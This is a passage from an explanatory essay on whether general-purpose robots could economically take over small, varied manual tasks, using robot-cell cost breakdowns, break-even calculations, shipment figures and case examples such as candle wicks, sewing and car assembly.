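# The economic case for general-purpose robots in manual work that was never automated

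## The argument and the terms it uses

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different manual tasks without new hardware or task-specific engineering. Companies in China, the United States and Europe are developing them. Many have chosen the humanoid form, which means roughly human proportions, two arms, and legs or a wheeled base.

Factories have used robot arms for some sixty years, but each arm typically repeats one task. People still unpack deliveries, load machines, fit small parts and pack boxes, and much of this work comes in small amounts. Automating a task that takes an hour or two a day saves the employer too little to repay the price of a purpose-built robot installation, which the next section calculates. If one robot could do many such tasks passably, the employer could spread its price across them, as employers do with a worker's wages.

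Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Factories have already given most of the tasks that suit a fixed robot arm to a fixed robot arm.
2. The manual work that remains includes many small, varied tasks.
3. Employers give those tasks to people because people are passable at almost everything. A new worker can learn most of them from a short demonstration and move between them during a shift.
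4. A machine with the same breadth could take the tasks over.

The robot has to do the same amount of acceptable work as the person who does the job now, for less money. It doesn't have to match a specialised machine. Some advocates hope for much more. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, the present wave of humanoids rests on the belief that robots with a human body plan will do everything humans can do, so nobody will need to build special-purpose robots. The four steps in the argument can hold even if that belief is false, because a robot that could handle only a small fraction of human tasks might still pay for itself, provided enough of those tasks occur at one site.

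The description of what fixed arms do is well supported. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) draws on interviews with robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. It found that traditional robots mostly do highly repetitive tasks that stay the same for the life of a production line. The economics are worse for small and medium-sized firms, which make many products in short runs.

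It is harder to establish that arms have taken *most* of the tasks that suit them. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that installations of industrial robots rose 11% in 2025 and the number in use rose 9%. New factories presumably explain part of that growth. But the federation, an industry body that has compiled robot statistics for three decades, also says that easier programming and integration are opening automation to new applications and customers. As fixed robots become cheaper to install, they therefore suit more tasks and leave fewer for general-purpose robots. The remaining tasks also stay manual for different reasons. Some, such as sewing, take up plenty of hours but are hard to automate.

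### How fixed and general-purpose robots work

A conventional industrial robot is an arm with several motor-driven joints and a tool at the end, such as a gripper or a welding gun. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows the international standard in its statistics, defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes", where an axis is a movable joint.

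To prepare the arm for a task, a technician typically steers it to each point on its route and stores the positions, or writes the route as a program. In production, a signal starts the program, for example when a sensor detects a part or the computer that controls the line registers its arrival. The arm then follows the stored route, closing its gripper at one point and opening it at another. It can do this all day at high speed and with millimetre-level precision.

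In the basic arrangement, the robot follows its programmed motions without measuring where the part is. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* explains that the factory therefore has to deliver every part in the same place and orientation, or the motions will not meet it properly. Engineers surround the arm with feeders, guides and clamps that hold each part in position, and usually a fence that keeps people out of its reach. The arm itself is "multipurpose", as the definition says, since it could weld car bodies or stack boxes, but its program and the equipment around it tie it to one task.

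A general-purpose robot repeats a loop instead of following a stored route. Cameras take images, and a learned model (a neural network trained on examples) uses them and an instruction such as "put the brackets in the blue bin" to compute the next short stretch of movement. The motors carry out that movement, the cameras take new images, and the model computes again. If somebody has pushed the bin ten centimetres to the left, the new images show its new position and the model can adjust the movement. Engineers call many of these networks vision-language-action (VLA) models, after their two inputs and their output.

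The training examples come largely from people. Some wear sensors while they do real tasks, and others steer robots remotely while a computer records the images and movements. Policy Gradients notes that such recordings transfer more easily to a robot with a human-like body, which is one reason to build humanoids. A later section considers whether the human shape suits the work itself.

This flexibility makes the result less certain. A stored route ends at the same point every time, while a learned model's output depends on what the cameras pick up and how closely the scene resembles the training examples. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, the roboticist says that even a stereo camera, which has two lenses, like a pair of eyes, does not let a robot really map where everything is in space. People can clear a dinner table with one eye shut because they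 know a lot about how objects behave.

The two designs also overlap. Engineers have begun adding cameras and learned software to ordinary robot arms, though Policy Gradients describes the results as still limited to repetitive and predictable actions.

### Terms for the work and its cost

A *task* is one piece of manual work with a definite result, such as moving cartons from a conveyor to a pallet. A *job* is all the tasks an employer gives to one person. A worker who no longer stacks cartons may still have to receive deliveries, print labels and clear jams, so the employer saves some hours but saves a wage only if enough hours add up. A *small task* is a manual task that takes too few hours a year at one site to repay the cost of a robot cell.

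A *robot cell* is a robot arm installed with the tooling, fixtures, sensors, guarding and program that one task needs. *Integration cost* is everything an employer spends, apart from the robot itself, to make a robot do a particular task at a particular site. Whether a task is too small to automate depends on these costs, so the same 500 hours of work could be too little to justify one cell but enough to justify a cheaper one.

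*Fully loaded labour cost* is what an hour of work costs the employer, including wages, benefits, payroll taxes and overhead. It is the usual figure to compare with the cost of a robot hour, although it can somewhat overstate the savings from using a robot. Wages and payroll taxes fall when an employer needs fewer hours of work, but overhead such as supervision and floor space may not.

A *drop-in replacement* is a machine that takes over a person's task without changes to the workplace, the product or the other workers' routines. The appeal is clear in a factory, where conveyors run at hand height and people reach the machines by walkways and stairs. Policy Gradients argues that humanoids could substitute one-for-one for people in such spaces without much retrofitting. A robot that can climb the stairs still doesn't fully meet the definition if it needs a fenced-off area or a colleague to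 lay out its parts in special trays, because these add integration costs. Machines can meet the definition to different degrees, and later sections count any shortfall as a cost.

### How many robots there are, and how many do paid work

Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. They installed over 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China, and the International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. But manufacturing employees still far outnumber robots. In November 2026 the federation put the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one robot for every 66 people. Even South Korea, which has the highest density, has more than nine employees per robot. These ratios do not show how many of those employees do manual work, but the number could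 be large.

Outside the factory, businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half were for transport and logistics, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints the federation's announcement. Most of the best-selling types have one function, such as carrying goods or cleaning floors.

Humanoids are far fewer, and the counts vary with the definition. The federation's first tally was about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. The tally leaves out consumer and military machines, Reuters (2026) reported in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, and the published figure covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres. The market research firm IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipments in 2025. Small humanoids, which sell well to laboratories and entertainers,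 probably account for much of the difference.

Shipments then grew quickly. Sellers (2026) reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that IDC counted close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. For the same period, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, which brings its total for the year so far to over 38,000. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Counterpoint's 2026 total will be around 54,000.

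Most of these machines do not do the kind of work that the argument is about. IDC estimated that some 70% of first-half shipments went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. Sellers says the other 30%, about 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025. That description is probably too generous. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), in *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), reports that IDC's other categories include shops, tourism and private households, where people have started to buy small humanoids for children's education and for company.

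Counterpoint Research uses more relevant categories. Manufacturing took 13% of first-half shipments and warehousing and logistics took 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. By comparison, factories install roughly 300,000 conventional industrial robots in an average half-year. TechNode reports over 70% of humanoids in an industrial and commercial category, but a category that broad can include robots that greet shoppers.

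Even the figure of 4,000 may overstate the number of robots at work, because it counts deliveries and a delivered robot may spend its first year in trials. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers' pilots involved only a handful of robots, or some dozens at most. IT Brief Australia, citing IDC data, reported that the American makers Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics were still largely at the pilot stage in 2025 and shipped only tens of units. A reasonable estimate is that at most a few thousand humanoids began paid manual work in the first half of 2026. Many of those probably had human help, since the federation's announcement on LiveNews.co.nz describes most current applications as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. The announcement also lists the lack of a strong business case, particularly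 in industry, among the obstacles to wider use.

The count of humanoid shipments also doesn't show whether the robots are general-purpose in practice. Agility's Digit moves plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia, and Figure's robots loaded sheet-metal parts for BMW in South Carolina. Sellers notes that each deployment he describes covers one task in one controlled area. A humanoid that only moves totes has the same economic problem as a robot cell, because one task has to justify the full purchase price. The count may also miss general-purpose robots that aren't humanoid, such as a pair of arms on a cart.

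### A plant with eight small tasks

Later sections test the argument on an invented plant that makes small metal and plastic goods. It has eight manual tasks:

- emptying delivered cartons into storage bins
- loading a drilling machine
- fitting rubber feet to a casing
- wiping and checking finished parts
- collecting parts into kits
- folding instruction leaflets into boxes
- labelling cartons
- stacking cartons on pallets

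Each of the eight tasks takes 350 hours a year, or about an hour and twenty-five minutes on each of 250 working days. Together they take 2,800 hours, the work of about 1.4 full-time employees at 2,000 hours a year. At a fully loaded labour cost of $30 an hour, each task costs the plant $10,500 a year, and all eight cost $84,000.

The tasks are unrelated in that the tooling, fixtures and program for one would not help with another. None of them is anyone's whole job. Several employees fit them in around other duties, and someone else steps in when one of those employees is away.

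The example simplifies by assuming eight tasks of equal size in one plant. Real tasks differ in size, and a plant with one task of 2,000 hours and several tiny ones would face a different choice. Because all eight tasks are in the same plant, a single machine could in principle reach them all, though two of them may well need doing at the same time.

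## What it costs to automate one task with a robot cell

One of the eight tasks in the invented plant is fitting rubber feet to a casing. A worker takes a casing from a tray, turns it over, presses four feet into their holes and sets the casing on a rack. The worker needs a bench and a box of feet, while a robot arm needs far more equipment around it. Most of the cost of a cell comes from that equipment and the engineering behind it.

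### How an integrator builds a cell

Manufacturers often hire an *integrator*, a company that designs and installs automated equipment. Many large robot makers also do this work. Some of the companies that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed complained that there were too few integrators to meet demand.

The integrator's engineer first times the worker, works out how many casings an hour the plant needs and notes everything that varies, such as casings from a second supplier. The worker may also do things that nobody wrote down, like setting aside a cracked casing. Whitney (2004) points out in *Assembly System Design Issues*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that people overlap operations, for example by inspecting a part while moving it and turning it over. A cell may need a separate inspection step with its own camera or sensor.

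The engineer then chooses or designs the tools at the end of the arm. One tool has to hold a casing without scratching it, and another has to press in a soft rubber foot. A large maker of consumer products told Sanneman and colleagues that robot grippers are still far less capable than human hands. To handle a new object, the company often has to redesign the whole cell around a different gripper.

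Since the arm follows a stored route, the parts must be in known positions. A *fixture*, a shaped holder, keeps the casing upside down and still. The feet might come from a bowl feeder, a vibrating bowl in which small parts climb a spiral track and come out one at a time, the right way up. Somebody still has to fill the bowl and bring the casings, unless the plant also buys a conveyor. Whitney counts tools and the presentation of parts as fixed costs, because the plant pays for them in full no matter how few casings it makes.

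The integrator then adds safety equipment, either a fence whose gate stops the robot when opened or a row of light beams that stops the robot when somebody crosses them. Even an arm designed to work alongside workers may need a barrier, because the tool or the part can also hurt people. One electronics manufacturer in the interviews used such arms but kept them behind Plexiglass because the parts had sharp edges.

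The program has to set the arm's route, coordinate the arm with the feeder, the clamps and the computer that controls the line, and respond to mishaps such as a missing foot. One robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that the industry uses 17 to 20 communication protocols, which makes it harder to connect equipment from different suppliers.

The integrator then runs the cell and corrects it until it makes good parts at the required rate. The interviewees described manufacturers and integrators adjusting a line repeatedly over long periods before it worked properly. The plant may still need the worker during this time.

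Employees also have to learn to restart the cell, clear jams and make repairs. Companies often find it too expensive to train their own maintenance staff, according to *11 reasons robots struggle to scale in high-mix manufacturing* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). High-mix manufacturing means making many different products, usually in small numbers.

Spending continues after production begins. If the plant changes the casing, the cell may need a new fixture, new stored positions and perhaps a new gripper. One robot maker in the interviews called the cost of such small changes "re-integration". Unplanned changes can also be expensive. The consumer products maker's camera system broke down after small changes to the parts, and the company said that slightly different lighting could have the same effect.

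LANPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration*, a guide from an engineering firm, breaks down the price of a typical cell. The arm and its controller account for 30–40%. Controls, integration and programming account for another 25–35%, tooling 10–20%, fixtures and part presentation 10–15%, guarding 8–12%, and commissioning and training 5–8%. The robot therefore appears to be usually less than half of the price, though these shares are only indicative because the firm sells integration services.

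A plant can avoid some of this work if its task is common enough. According to *Time and Money*, a guide to the cost of industrial robots, suppliers sell ready-made cells for jobs such as arc welding and smoothing the edges of small parts. A buyer can start production in days rather than weeks. Suppliers in effect spread the engineering for these cells over many customers, so they are unlikely to offer one for a task specific to a single plant, such as the one with the rubber feet.

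### What the plant loses when the task ends

If the plant stops making the casing after three years, the study, program, testing and fixture have no further use. The gripper might suit another part, though probably only with changes. The fence and sensors could go into another cell, and in principle so could the arm.

Manufacturers often scrap even the arm. A carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that when it takes down a line, scrapping all the robots is often more economical than reusing them, and the maker of consumer products said the same. Reusing an old arm saves little because robots are cheap compared with the engineering needed to adapt them to a second use.

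The arm could last much longer than most products. Robot makers told the interviewers that their minimum target was typically 16,000 hours and that some robots lasted 80,000. A robot that fitted feet for 350 hours a year would take more than 45 years to reach even the lower figure. The plant therefore has to recover its money within the life of the task.

### What a cell costs

The most detailed public breakdown comes from Sirkin and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, who in 2015 estimated the cost of a typical spot-welding robot in the US car industry. Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, a paper on how firms choose between robots and workers, reproduce the chart. Its figures, in thousands of dollars and without adjustment for inflation, are:

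| Cost item | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 | 2020 (projected) | 2025 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, including software | 55 | 43 | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Peripherals, such as barriers and sensors | 33 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| Systems engineering, such as programming and installation | 81 | 62 | 46 | 39 | 33 |
| Project management | 13 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 182 | 156 | 133 | 117 | 104 |

The total fell by $49,000 between 2005 and 2014. Engineering costs fell by $35,000 and robot costs by $22,000, while spending on peripherals rose by $12,000. By 2014 the robot made up a quarter of the total and integration the rest. These totals are better read as the cost of buying and installing a robotic welder, because the chart has no row for electricity, repairs or operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Robots replacing human factory workers at faster pace* (2015) described them as the cost of owning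 and operating one.

The last two columns are forecasts from 2015. For the robot, two newer estimates are close to the projected $28,000, one below it and one above. The Robot Report, drawing on the research firm Interact Analysis, puts the average revenue from an industrial robot at $25,600 in 2024, down from about $31,100 in 2018. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives a market value of $16.7 billion, and Francis (2025), in *Global robot demand in factories ‘doubles over 10 years’*, reports 542,000 robots for 2024, which works out to about $31,000 each.

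North American buyers pay more than the world average, at about $60,000 per robot. They ordered 9,055 robots for $543 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3*, citing the Association for Advancing Automation. They may be buying larger robots, or their orders may include more equipment, but an American plant may still be unable to buy at the world average.

There is less evidence on integration costs. One large robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. At that ratio, a $25,600 robot would cost roughly $128,000 to $154,000 with integration included. The dollar ranges in LANPDT's guide add up to between $111,000 and $280,000. Both ranges start above the projected $104,000, so that projection was probably optimistic for a cell that an integrator designs from scratch. Car factories also buy spot-welding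 robots in large numbers and can reuse much of the engineering from one robot to the next. However, a light task such as fitting feet could use a smaller and cheaper arm than welding does.

The calculations below use $104,000, which if anything favours the cell.

### How many hours a task needs

A cell pays for itself if it costs less than the labour it saves:

fixed cost < hours a year × saving per hour × years of use

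The hours are the time a person would have spent on the task, however long the robot takes. With a fixed cost of $104,000, a saving of $30 an hour and five years of use, a cell recovers its cost only if the task takes at least 104,000 ÷ (30 × 5) = 693 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. Each task in the invented plant takes 350 hours a year, so a cell would need almost ten years to recover its cost.

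This simple version flatters the cell in two ways. It treats a dollar saved in year five as if it were worth a dollar today, and it leaves out running costs. Whitney (2004), in *Economic Analysis of Assembly Systems*, corrects the first problem by treating the investment like a mortgage. The plant spreads the fixed cost over equal yearly payments that include a return on the money. The share of the fixed cost that it must recover each year is

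*f* = *r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)

where *r* is the yearly return that the company requires and *n* is the number of years. The condition for a worthwhile cell becomes

hours a year × saving per hour > *f* × fixed cost + yearly running cost

Whitney gives required returns of 15% to 35% and horizons of two to five years or more. At 15% over five years, *f* is 0.298, so the cell must save about $31,000 a year. Many companies use a cruder test, requiring the savings to equal the purchase price within a set *payback period*. According to a DFMA tutorial, buyers of automatic assembly machines usually want their money back within eighteen months to three years. The tutorial links this to each machine generally being built for one purpose, which presumably leaves the buyer with little to sell if the product fails.

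The hours that a $104,000 cell needs at $30 an hour depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Five years of use, no required return or running costs | 693 |
| 15% return over five years | 1,034 |
| Three-year payback | 1,156 |
| 15% return over five years, plus $5,000 a year in running costs | 1,201 |
| 35% return over five years | 1,562 |
| Eighteen-month payback | 2,311 |

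The assumed $5,000 is meant to cover repairs, electricity and small changes. Paying a worker to attend the robot can cost more than that. In one of Whitney's examples, each robot station takes a quarter of a worker's time. At that rate, the saving falls from $30 to $22.50 an hour, and the 1,034 hours in the second row rise to 1,379.

A discount on the robot would not be enough to justify automating the plant's 350-hour tasks. Each task costs $10,500 a year in labour. If running costs are $5,000 a year, the remaining $5,500 justifies an investment of only about $18,400 at a 15% return over five years. The arm alone costs $28,000, so the plant would lose money even if integration were free. Cells for all eight tasks would cost $832,000 and save at most $84,000 a year.

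Higher wages reduce the hours of work needed to justify a cell. At $60 an hour, the simple calculation puts the requirement at 347 hours, so each of the eight tasks would just qualify, although a 15% return raises it to 517 hours. Extra shifts matter even more. Many stations in car factories occupy one person on each of two shifts. Such a station takes 4,000 hours a year and costs $120,000 in labour, so a cell could repay its price in less than a year.

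Companies also automate for reasons the formula leaves out. Those interviewed by Sanneman and colleagues mentioned quality, labour shortages and physical strain on an ageing workforce. A plant that can't find anyone to do a job may install a cell that labour savings alone wouldn't justify. The formula can also overstate the saving, since cutting 350 hours of work may not take anyone off the payroll.

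### Cost per unit and production volume

Assembly engineers usually make the same decision by comparing the cost of each finished unit under three methods: people, programmable robots, and special-purpose machines that repeat one sequence at high speed. Whitney's lecture gives a formula for each method, using the number of parts in a unit (*N*), the seconds needed to fit each part (*T*), the units made per year (*Q*) and the yearly share of the investment (*f*).

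Manual assembly costs *N* × *T* × wage ÷ 3,600 per unit, which is the labour time multiplied by the wage. This hardly changes with volume, because a plant that doubles its output needs roughly twice as many workers. A special-purpose machine needs one station for each part, so a unit costs *f* × *N* × station price ÷ *Q*. The plant pays for the stations even when it doesn't use them fully, so the cost per unit halves each time the volume doubles.

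Programmable robots fall between the two. The plant can add robots as output grows, so the cost of the robots and their attendants behaves like a wage. But each part needs its own tool, and that cost has to be divided by the volume:

unit cost = attendants' labour + share of the robots + *f* × *N* × tool price ÷ *Q*

To see the effect, take the product in Whitney's example, which has ten parts that each take five seconds to fit. A special-purpose station costs $50,000, a robot tool $10,000, and each robot needs a quarter of a worker. Whitney used 2004 wages. Substituting $30 an hour, a $28,000 robot and an *f* of 0.30 gives these costs per unit, if robots and workers can be divided into fractions:

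| Units a year | People | Programmable robots | Special-purpose machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $0.42 | $0.76 | $3.00 |
| 200,000 | $0.42 | $0.31 | $0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.42 | $0.19 | $0.15 |

Manual assembly is cheapest up to about 118,000 units a year, robots are cheapest from there to about 738,000, and the special-purpose machine is cheapest above that. Assembling 118,000 units by hand would take about 1,640 hours a year, so the unit-cost comparison can also be expressed as a break-even in hours. This break-even is close to those in the stricter rows of the earlier table.

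The range of production volumes in which the robots are cheapest is sensitive to their speed. Whitney's other lecture gives typical times of three to five seconds for a person handling small parts and five to ten for a small robot. If the robots need ten seconds per part while people still need five, the robots are cheapest only between about 327,000 and 369,000 units.

Scientific American's *Computer-controlled Assembly*, an early article about an experimental programmable robot, suggested that such robots would be cost-effective at lower volumes than special-purpose machines. In 1987, Boothroyd's *Design for Assembly* compared the costs of assembling a small metal product with 24 parts. Assembly by hand cost 98 cents. Robots would cut that by 61% at 200,000 units a year, and high-speed machines by 86% at an assumed volume of 2.4 million. Boothroyd concluded that robots compete with people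 at a few hundred thousand units a year. The trade magazine *Assembly* still describes annual volume as the strongest influence on the choice of method.

"Lower volume" in this literature therefore means something quite different from the work in the invented plant. A robot that is flexible by the standards of 1987 or 2004 still needs hundreds of thousands of units that are similar enough to share tools. A factory that makes 20,000 units each of ten designs has the same labour hours as one that makes 200,000 units of a single design, but it may have to buy ten sets of tools.

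The table counts workers and robots in fractions, but a plant that needs 0.2 of a robot has to buy a whole one. If the arm stands in a cell built for one task, it sits idle for the rest of the week, whereas a worker needed for 0.2 of the week can be given other tasks.

### Why small firms buy fewer robots

Small manufacturers are more likely to be in this position because their production runs are short and varied. Sanneman and colleagues point out that any change in the assembly process may mean reprogramming the robots or rebuilding part of the line. Small firms also tend to have less capital and fewer engineers. A large company can learn to do without integrators. The electronics manufacturer in the interviews brought the work in-house, and although it was slow at first and made several mistakes, it considered the experience worth the extra cost. A firm that needs one cell every few years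 has little chance to recover that investment.

The nine interviews are limited evidence about small firms, because the three manufacturers that used robots in production were all large multinationals. The study's claims about small firms come from these manufacturers, companies that sell to small firms, and research institutes that work with industry. Their account is plausible and agrees with the arithmetic, but small firms might have given other reasons, such as difficulty in borrowing.

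A separate MIT project visited 34 smaller manufacturers, with 500 employees or fewer, in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona, according to the Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find*. Only one had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years, and a Japanese multinational had acquired that company and paid for the automation. The other Ohio plants had bought one robot in total. In the Lincoln Daily News version of the story, Rich Gent, who runs a machine shop with 55 employees, says robots make sense in big factories that make the same thing every day, "but not for us."

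Official statistics also show that larger enterprises are more likely to use robots. In 2018, 25% of EU enterprises with at least 250 employees used robots, compared with 12% of those with 50 to 249 and 5% of those with 10 to 49, according to Daily Sabah's *EU data 7 percent of enterprises used robots last year* (2019). A survey by INE, Spain's statistics office, found a similar pattern, with 25%, 14% and 7%.

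These percentages show that small firms seldom use robots, but they can't show that the cost of integration is the reason. A firm counts as a user if it has one robot, and a firm with 500 employees has many more tasks that might suit one than a firm with 25. If every group of 25 employees had the same independent 5% chance of having a robot, 64% of 500-person firms would have at least one, compared with 5% of 25-person firms. That gap is larger than the one in the surveys. The surveys also cover service robots and industries outside manufacturing.

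Some small firms find enough repetitive work. In another INE survey, enterprises with 10 to 49 employees that used robots averaged about three each. *Disparities in robot adoption among U.S. manufacturers*, based on a survey of 428 establishments, found that early adopters were mainly large plants in the car industry but robots were spreading to smaller plants.

Cheaper integration could speed this up. AMT, an American association for manufacturing technology, reports the robot maker ABB's claim that its latest simulation software can cut costs by up to 40% by letting engineers design and test a production line on a computer. This is a vendor's best case, but if the saving applied to the whole $104,000, the simplest break-even would fall from 693 hours a year to 416. That would justify a cell for many more tasks, though not for any of the eight in the invented plant.

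## Why some manual work is still done by people

The tasks in the invented plant are still manual because each takes only 350 hours a year, while a cell needs at least 693 hours of work a year even on the most lenient test. With ten times as much work, the plant could hire an integrator and automate. But some factories have enormous amounts of a single kind of work and still use people for it, because nobody has built a machine that does it well enough.

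A task is *too small* if engineers know how to automate it but one site has too few hours of the work to repay the cost. It is *too hard* if no machine can do it well enough at a cost that even the largest employer could recover. Sharing a general-purpose robot among several tasks can make small tasks worth automating, but hard tasks need a more capable machine, which need not be general-purpose. For example, if someone developed a gripper and a learned model that could handle cloth, a factory with hundreds of sewing workers could install them at fixed stations.

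Whether a task is too small or too hard to automate is partly a question of money. Suppose that automating a task would take $50 million of research. An employer paying $30 an hour for labor would have to save about 333,000 hours of work a year to recover that sum in five years, which is the work of some 167 full-time people. Few sites have that much of one task, and the research might fail.

The employers who do the most of a task can help show whether size is the reason others still do it by hand. If they use machines while smaller employers don't, size is the likely obstacle. If they also do the task by hand, there is some other obstacle.

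### Labelling caps and straightening wicks

Whether it is worth automating the labelling of bottle caps depends on how many a company labels. *How AlgaeBarn Used Industrial Automation to Eliminate Manual Cap Labeling* (Chinthamanipeta, 2026) describes a machine that an aquaculture company built for itself. It labels 450 caps an hour, checks the position of each label with a camera and should save $40,000 to $50,000 a year. If all of that were labour at $30 an hour, the task took roughly 1,300 to 1,700 hours a year, enough to pass most of the tests in the previous section. Building the machine in-house probably also reduced the engineering cost. A company with a fifth of the volume would save only $8,000 to $10,000 a year and might sensibly keep labelling by hand, even though the same machine would work there.

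Candle wicks are a less clear case. Alene Candles makes candles for other companies' brands at factories in New Hampshire and Ohio. *Business scents* (Cote, 2023) describes a tour of the New Hampshire factory, where a machine pours hot wax into glass jars and a conveyor takes them to workers, who inspect the candles and make adjustments, such as making sure the wicks are straight. This looks like a typical small task that takes a few seconds and remains after a company has automated the rest of the line.

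But Alene makes more than 100 million candles a year. If one wick in ten needed straightening and each took three seconds, the company would spend about 8,300 hours a year on the task, twelve times the lowest break-even of 693 hours. If that work were spread evenly over more than twelve production lines, though, each line would fall below the break-even. The person who straightens the wicks also inspects the candles, so the company might still need that person even if a machine did the straightening.

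Variety also makes the work harder to automate, in two ways. First, products differ from one another. Alene's candles weigh anywhere from a couple of ounces to nearly three pounds and come in glass, metal or ceramic containers, and a fixture for one container may not fit another. This divides a large task into many small ones. Second, units of the same product vary. One wick leans left and the next leans right, so an arm that follows a stored route will miss some of them, however many candles the factory makes. The machine must be able to detect each wick's position and adjust to it.

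*Understanding the type of risks in industrial automation*, a post on the forum of the automation equipment supplier Vention, treats variation between units as the main obstacle. It responds to a Wall Street Journal article about Alene's wicks, and distinguishes "technology risk", whether the parts of a cell can work together at all, from "process risk", whether the cell keeps working when its inputs vary. According to the post, the technology for straightening wicks already exists, but the ability to handle large variations has improved little. The post also suggests a cheaper solution, using a disposable piece of cardboard to hold the wick in the centre while the wax is poured. This is one supplier's opinion, and nobody reports testing the cardboard at Alene. People probably still straighten wicks partly because the job is small and partly because it is hard to automate. A shared robot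 would help only if it could also find and move a thin wick in hot wax without spoiling the surface.

### Sewing and final car assembly

Millions of people sew for a living, many of them in factories where hundreds of workers do similar operations. Sewing machines have long made the stitches, but an operator still picks up limp pieces of cloth, lines up the edges and guides them under the needle while the material stretches and folds. Unlike a metal bracket, cloth changes shape when a gripper lifts it, so a robot can't rely on knowing where the edge will be a moment later.

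Soft materials cause similar problems in making sports shoes, and manufacturers have had strong reasons to solve them. McGraw Hill's *Shoemakers Struggle to Automate Sneaker Production* (2025), a teaching summary of a newspaper report, says that Nike had shut down its automation project by 2019. Adidas and Under Armour likewise returned most production to Asia. The brands kept relying on overseas factories even after new American tariffs on goods from China, Vietnam and Indonesia.

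Low wages partly explain why people still do this work. If a worker costs an assumed $3 an hour, a $104,000 cell with a five-year life has to replace about 6,900 hours of work a year to break even, instead of 693. That is about three and a half full-time workers, and a large shoe factory could easily have that many people on one operation. Low wages alone would therefore not have prevented automation if a cell at the usual price could do the work.

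Changing styles matter more. McGraw Hill stresses that customers demand constant change. If each cell were useful for only one year before the style changed, it would need about 34,700 hours of work in that year, equivalent to about seventeen workers. Shoes and clothes are therefore hard to automate both because the material is difficult to handle and because each style may not provide enough work. A robot that could switch styles without new tooling would solve the second problem, but it would still have to handle the material.

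Final assembly, where workers fit seats, wiring, trim and other parts to a painted car body, is a clearer test because wages are high and volumes are large. As the previous section noted, a cell at a two-shift station could repay its price in less than a year. Carmakers also know robots well from decades of using them for welding. If a $104,000 cell could do the work at such a station, they would presumably have bought it.

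Carmakers have tried to automate more of their work. In a report carried by the American radio station WYSU (2019), Jeff Moore, then Volvo's vice president of manufacturing in the Americas, said that the company first looks to give robots monotonous and physically demanding jobs. Welding is a natural choice because of its heat and sparks, but elsewhere on the line, he said, "the human touch has a lot of advantages." Tesla automated more heavily at its factory in Fremont, California. Elon Musk later admitted that this was a miscalculation and wrote that "humans are underrated." These remarks are at least seven years old, so they explain why the work stayed manual then but don't show what robots can do now, which a later section examines.

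Even in car assembly, the small amount of work in each operation is part of the reason people still do it. If the workers at a two-shift station divide their 4,000 hours a year equally among eight operations, each operation takes 500 hours, which is too little to justify a separate robot cell. One arm could do several of them by changing tools, but the plant would have to pay for each tool, fixture and program. A general-purpose robot with good enough hands would avoid much of that cost. Car assembly might therefore suit such a robot better than one would expect from its large volumes, provided that the robot can do all the operations at the station, including the hardest.

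### Measuring the effect of scale in computer vision

The best measurements of how much work is done on too small a scale to be worth automating come from *computer vision*, software that interprets images. Many workers do visual tasks, such as checking products for defects. A company could automate such a task by *fine-tuning* a general image model, which means training it further on pictures from that task. Fine-tuning costs roughly the same whether the company has five people doing the task or five thousand, so it resembles the integration cost of a robot cell.

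Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), developed a method for estimating where that cost would be worth paying. Earlier studies had mostly asked whether AI might be able to do a task. Svanberg and colleagues added the employer's decision, in four steps:

1. They searched the US Labor Department's database of occupations, O\*NET, and identified 420 tasks that computer vision could in principle do.
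2. They surveyed people familiar with each task about the accuracy it requires, since a system that makes more mistakes than an acceptable worker can't replace one.
3. They estimated the cost of a system with that accuracy, including engineering, training pictures, computing and regular retraining.
4. They compared this cost with the pay of the workers who do the task at a firm, over five years and with a 5% discount rate. The firm automates if the system is cheaper.

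Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a small bakery whose five bakers cost $48,000 each a year. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's job, based on O\*NET data. A camera system could therefore save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year, which the researchers round to $14,000.

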